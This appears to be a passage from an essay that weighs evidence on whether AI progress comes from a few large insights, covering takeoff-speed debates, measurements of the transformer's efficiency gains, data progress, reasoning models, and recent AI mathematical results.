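The hardest possibility to exclude is a change in wiring, or in how neurons learn, that left no mark on any skull. Gradual growth in brain size is not evidence against it, since a brain can be rewired while it grows. The extra white matter and the longer arcuate fasciculus suggest that some rewiring did happen. The genetic evidence makes a late single mutation unlikely, but searches so far could have missed one that arose half a million years ago or earlier. To find such a change, researchers would have to show what human brain circuits compute that chimpanzee circuits do not, and they cannot learn this from skulls or stone tools.

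## Whether a few insights account for progress in AI

AI researchers can retrain a system without one of its components, which no one studying human evolution can do. They have used this method to measure how much individual insights contributed to progress in AI. These measurements would matter even if human evolution were a perfect guide to AI, and several critics of the forecasters' argument think human evolution is a very poor guide.

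### Whether a jump in evolution predicts one in AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that we can learn little from human evolution about how AI will progress. In his view, the ancestors of chimpanzees did not survive by doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection hardly favoured those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved the abilities may have been available for millions of years, and progress looked sudden once selection began to favour such changes. But engineers want AI to be useful at every stage, so they will probably make similar improvements as soon as they can, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes Christiano's argument at length.

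Smooth progress could still be very fast. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he sees about a one-in-three chance of a more sudden rise.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He points out that selection did not favour nuclear physics or metallurgy in humans either, yet a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build a nuclear power plant. He infers that a small addition to a chimpanzee's brain can make it far more general, whatever selection favours at the time, and that AI researchers could come across a similar addition. He also rejects the intuition that a system with 95% of the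 technology should have at least 10% of the impact, because chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

These arguments are partly compatible, since Christiano explains why the change came late and Yudkowsky describes its effects. But Yudkowsky's inference requires the change to have been small, and fossil and genetic evidence suggests several changes over at least two million years. People also owe some of their generality to culture.

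Ngo thinks engineers could overlook simple improvements too. Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). Developers also cannot train a network directly on usefulness. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained to predict text, and its other abilities were a by-product, much as the human brain's ability to do science was a by-product of evolution. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI. Christiano's argument requires both to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 15%, though Ngo describes his estimates as very rough.

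### Learning that used to die with the learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a more specific reason not to generalise from humans. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this reaches the next generation through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Once humans could pass on what they knew, they progressed suddenly without any sudden improvement in their brains.

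AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computation into one long training run and keep the result. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last one. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, carrying over all the earlier training would add only about 11% to the computation behind the newest model.

Pope does not rule out a sudden rise in AI abilities, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data. He thinks forecasters should study those processes directly instead of reasoning by analogy to apes.

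The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since every precedent has its own mechanism. Pope answered in the comments that a precedent is evidence of a general tendency only if it would have been less likely without that tendency. If culture made the human jump almost certain, the jump would have happened with or without such a tendency.

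The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. Suppose a general tendency would have made the human jump certain, and that without one, culture had a 50% chance of producing the jump. Observing the jump should then double our odds that the tendency exists (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2).

One critic's reason for doubt is that other animals already learn by imitation, yet none of them went further, which is odd if passing on more knowledge was so valuable. Perhaps humans first had to come across something specific, such as symbolic language, which would be more like a single insight. Pope's argument therefore weakens the human precedent without making it worthless.

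### Measuring an insight by the computation it saves

Researchers can test how much a component of an AI system contributes by running an ablation. They remove or replace the component, keep the data and computation the same, train the system again and compare the results. Biologists can't do the same with evolution, for example by rerunning the history of wrasses without their throat jaws. AI researchers usually measure an improvement by how much computation it saves. A new design that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10×.

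*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential early estimate of algorithmic progress without using ablations. It compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This trend implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the computation developers used grew about a millionfold.

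They credited the transformer with a 7.2× gain, about a fifth of the algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers introduced this architecture in 2017, and nearly all large language models since then have used it or a close variant. The leading earlier design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer can instead refer directly to all the earlier words as it processes each one.

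The 95% interval for the transformer's gain runs from 3.3× to 45.7×. Newer models tended to have both better algorithms and more computation, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed the components of a small transformer one at a time to measure the effect of each change. These components included the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training and the way it keeps track of word order. Most changes gave a gain well below 2×. Combined with the switch from an LSTM, they gave a gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The effects of the improvements partly overlap, so adding one reduces the gain from the next.

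Other studies suggest further gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Including these gains brings the total to about 76×, still nearly 300 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

### A gain that grows with scale

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. They measured prediction error after subtracting the part that no model could remove, and found how quickly it fell as computation increased. The error is proportional to computation to the power −*α*, so a design with a larger *α* benefits more from scale. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much computation:

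| Design | *α* | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000× |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400× |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700× |

The two transformers scale almost equally well, so the components that researchers added after 2017 barely changed the exponent. The LSTM scales much worse. With these exponents, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77× for the budgets of 2017, and they extended the trend to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

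| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The total is about 3,360×, within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' estimate. The second change corrected advice that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave in 2020, which was to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of data should grow as fast as the network. This discovery was valuable, but it concerned how to scale a network rather than how to organise one, so only one of the two changes that account for 88% of the gain, the transformer, is an architectural insight.

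These results support Yudkowsky's view that a single insight can produce a large gain, but not his view that it needs little computation to do so. A small team that discovered the transformer but had only small computers would have gained much less than 352×. The insight and the scale each increased the gain from the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

The 352× figure is also very uncertain, because it is extrapolated from experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) criticizes this "heroic" extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude in computation. Gundlach and colleagues tested the result's sensitivity by making the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the curves fixed at a point they had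 measured, and from 17× to over two million when they did not. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. One training method seemed much worse than another for transformers until researchers found suitable settings that removed most of the difference. Better settings for large LSTMs might likewise reduce the transformer's lead.

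If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline researchers choose. For example, a series of modern transformers could share the same mixture-of-experts design and differ only in that each uses more computation than the last. Their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay at twice that of ordinary transformers. Years of apparently steady algorithmic progress could therefore come from one old insight and growing computation.

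### What improved after the transformer

Better training data seems to have contributed more to progress since 2019 than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest budget, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7×. Together they gave about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year, which is less than the 44× obtained by multiplying the two gains.

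This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because all the recipes were for transformers. Patel and Han measured progress after the largest architectural change, and tested models on questions instead of text prediction. They also warn that their experiments understate the value of model improvements. Many of these improvements prevent large training runs from failing, which a test on small models cannot detect. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text.

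Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress remains after subtracting the growth in computation. Byrnes gives his own breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the transformer made a huge difference, and that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm amount to perhaps 10×.

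Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2. He suggests that this reduction might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware and 8× from data. He chose these factors to show that his account was possible, so the fact that they multiply to 600 is not independent support for it.

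Byrnes sees this history as weak evidence for his own forecast. If developers get close to the best possible version of a new method soon after finding it, a new kind of AI might improve very quickly. But the transformer's development only partly fits this pattern. The mistake about model size and data lasted two years, partly because it did little harm until models became very large.

Epoch AI's review estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability now falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes the decline to better data and to a few insights whose value grows with scale, but acknowledges that these may not account for all of it. During the year before the review, abilities improved without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by insights that depend on scale.

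### The transformer as a key innovation

The transformer looks like a key innovation in the ecological sense, because it opened new uses for neural networks and the systems that use it came to dominate. The biologists' warnings therefore apply to it too.

Counting each lab's success with transformers as independent evidence would be pseudoreplication, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the leading Chinese labs all inherited the design from the same 2017 paper. Similarly, the many mammals with fur are not independent cases, because they inherited it from one ancestor. Ho and colleagues reduced a similar problem by using at most three models from any one paper. This prevents a single project from dominating the results, but the 103 transformers in their data still descend from one design.

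The transformer's spread also coincided with growth in computation. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and much of that growth came after 2017. Companies also built chips and software suited to transformers. Researchers can separate these causes with ablations, which a biologist studying a trait that arose once cannot do. But nobody has published a comparison with an LSTM trained with as much computation as a leading model, so researchers have reliably separated the causes only at small scale.

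In hindsight, people call the transformer an insight because it worked, but they rarely count the proposals that looked just as clever and failed. Gundlach and colleagues note that many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit. They also suggest that some designs might perform badly in small models and well in large ones. Researchers who test ideas only in small models would discard these designs, so the list of known insights may leave out good ideas as well as bad ones. The transformer's success is evidence that large insights exist, but to estimate how soon the next one might come, we would need to know how many attempts were made.

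Real replication would require a different architecture to match transformers at the same scale. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues compared Mamba models with transformers at eight billion parameters. Mamba, like a recurrent network, carries forward a summary of earlier text. Pure Mamba models matched transformers on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy or look up something earlier in the text. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used the transformer's attention mechanism did better than the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

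Hybrids have since grown larger. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, reported on a model with 48 billion parameters that used a more efficient recurrent mechanism in about three-quarters of its attention layers. It outperformed a model with full attention after the same training. This suggests that the exact design of the transformer is not essential. But it is only a partial replication, because both hybrids kept some full attention and so could still look directly at earlier text, which may be the part that matters.

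### Who won the 2008 debate

These results make it possible to judge some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued between 2008 and 2013. About 15 years after the debate began, a contributor to the forum LessWrong went through its text looking for predictions that one could check. The main ones were:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is computation or the algorithm more important? | The algorithm. A desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a human-level mind | Progress comes mainly when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods harder | Training budgets grew about a millionfold in nine years |
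| Would Cyc's hand-coded knowledge lead to AI? | No | It was a promising approach | Language models far surpassed it |
| Could AI projects share improvements? | Only with difficulty, because their designs would differ | Yes, as designs became more alike | Most labs adopted the transformer and many of the same improvements |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Far less than Hanson thought | Yes, a great deal | AlphaGo Zero mastered the game of Go without it, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing |
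| How many insights are missing? | About ten, or perhaps one or two important ones | Large ones are rare, and most progress comes from many small ones | Still in dispute |

The contributor thought Hanson had done a little better overall, mainly because of computation. Some readers disagreed. One argued that Hanson's view implied AI would need custom engineering for each skill, so he should have been very surprised by networks that learn many skills from one simple design. Another thought labs mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

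Both sides cite the GPT models as evidence for their view. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist, and that the truth had turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own arguments were. The contributor searched the debate and found no clear prediction of this kind by Yudkowsky. Hanson's side cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A critic replied that the main difference was more computation, and that a simple program would soon match GPT-4.

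One reader thought that if someone had sent either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, the papers would have helped more. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that neither would have helped very much alone. At a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might be worth only about 20 times as much computation. With modern chips and no papers, researchers would have needed 31,000 times as much computation to halve an LSTM's errors, unless the chips had led them to discover something better.

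Yudkowsky was therefore right that one fairly simple design could do many things, and Hanson was right that it would need enormous resources and that rivals would copy it. Copying matters most to their dispute over whether one project could pull far ahead. The transformer is about as large an insight as AI research has produced, and rivals could copy it because Google published it.

### Reasoning models and what labs keep secret

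The largest change since then may be training models to reason. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as using ten times more computation in pre-training. Reasoning models also take much more computation to run. Patel and Han likewise think many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this.

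Whether this counts as a new insight is debatable. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and the networks remained transformers. The novelty was in applying it at scale to models that already contained a great deal of knowledge, which is close to Hanson's claim that new architectures mostly rearrange old ideas. The gain was still large, but it did not give OpenAI a long lead, since the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less computation for training.

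It is hard to say how much recent progress came from this one change and how much from larger budgets, better data and many smaller improvements. Labs rarely publish how much computation they use for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI says there is too little public information to establish a trend. Most of the measurements above cover only pre-training. Researchers outside the labs can study the transformer years in some detail, but they lack the data to do the same for the period when AI improved most.

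### Whether language models lack a core

Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models lack a core of intelligence and owe their abilities almost entirely to imitating human text. Results from late 2026 make the second claim difficult to defend for mathematics. Researchers have used AI to prove some of the most famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and these had no existing proofs for a model to imitate.

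Some of these results do not look like rearrangements of known methods. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The same month, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models, without any human input, had found the main idea for an unexpectedly fast way of solving a central problem in logic.

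Models do much worse at some ordinary research. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

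A missing core could explain this contrast, but so could the way developers train the models. Pope's reply to Mowshowitz pointed out that a system can keep improving by practice only if something can tell its better attempts from its worse ones. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on problems that nobody has solved, but no such checker exists for the quality of a research report. Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own work to better work by humans, so they would be poor judges of their own practice.

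If models mainly lack good feedback, they should improve at research without a new architecture once developers find reliable ways to judge it. If they lack a core, better feedback on one kind of task should improve their work on that kind but help little with new ones. The proofs do not show which explanation is right. Byrnes's prediction that language models will never reach superintelligence could still be right, since he meant surpassing humans in essentially every field.

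Secrecy also complicates this test, because labs have not published the full designs of their strongest models and have not released some of them at all. If one of these models used a new kind of architecture, its proofs would be evidence of another large insight rather than of what the language models Byrnes was writing about can do.
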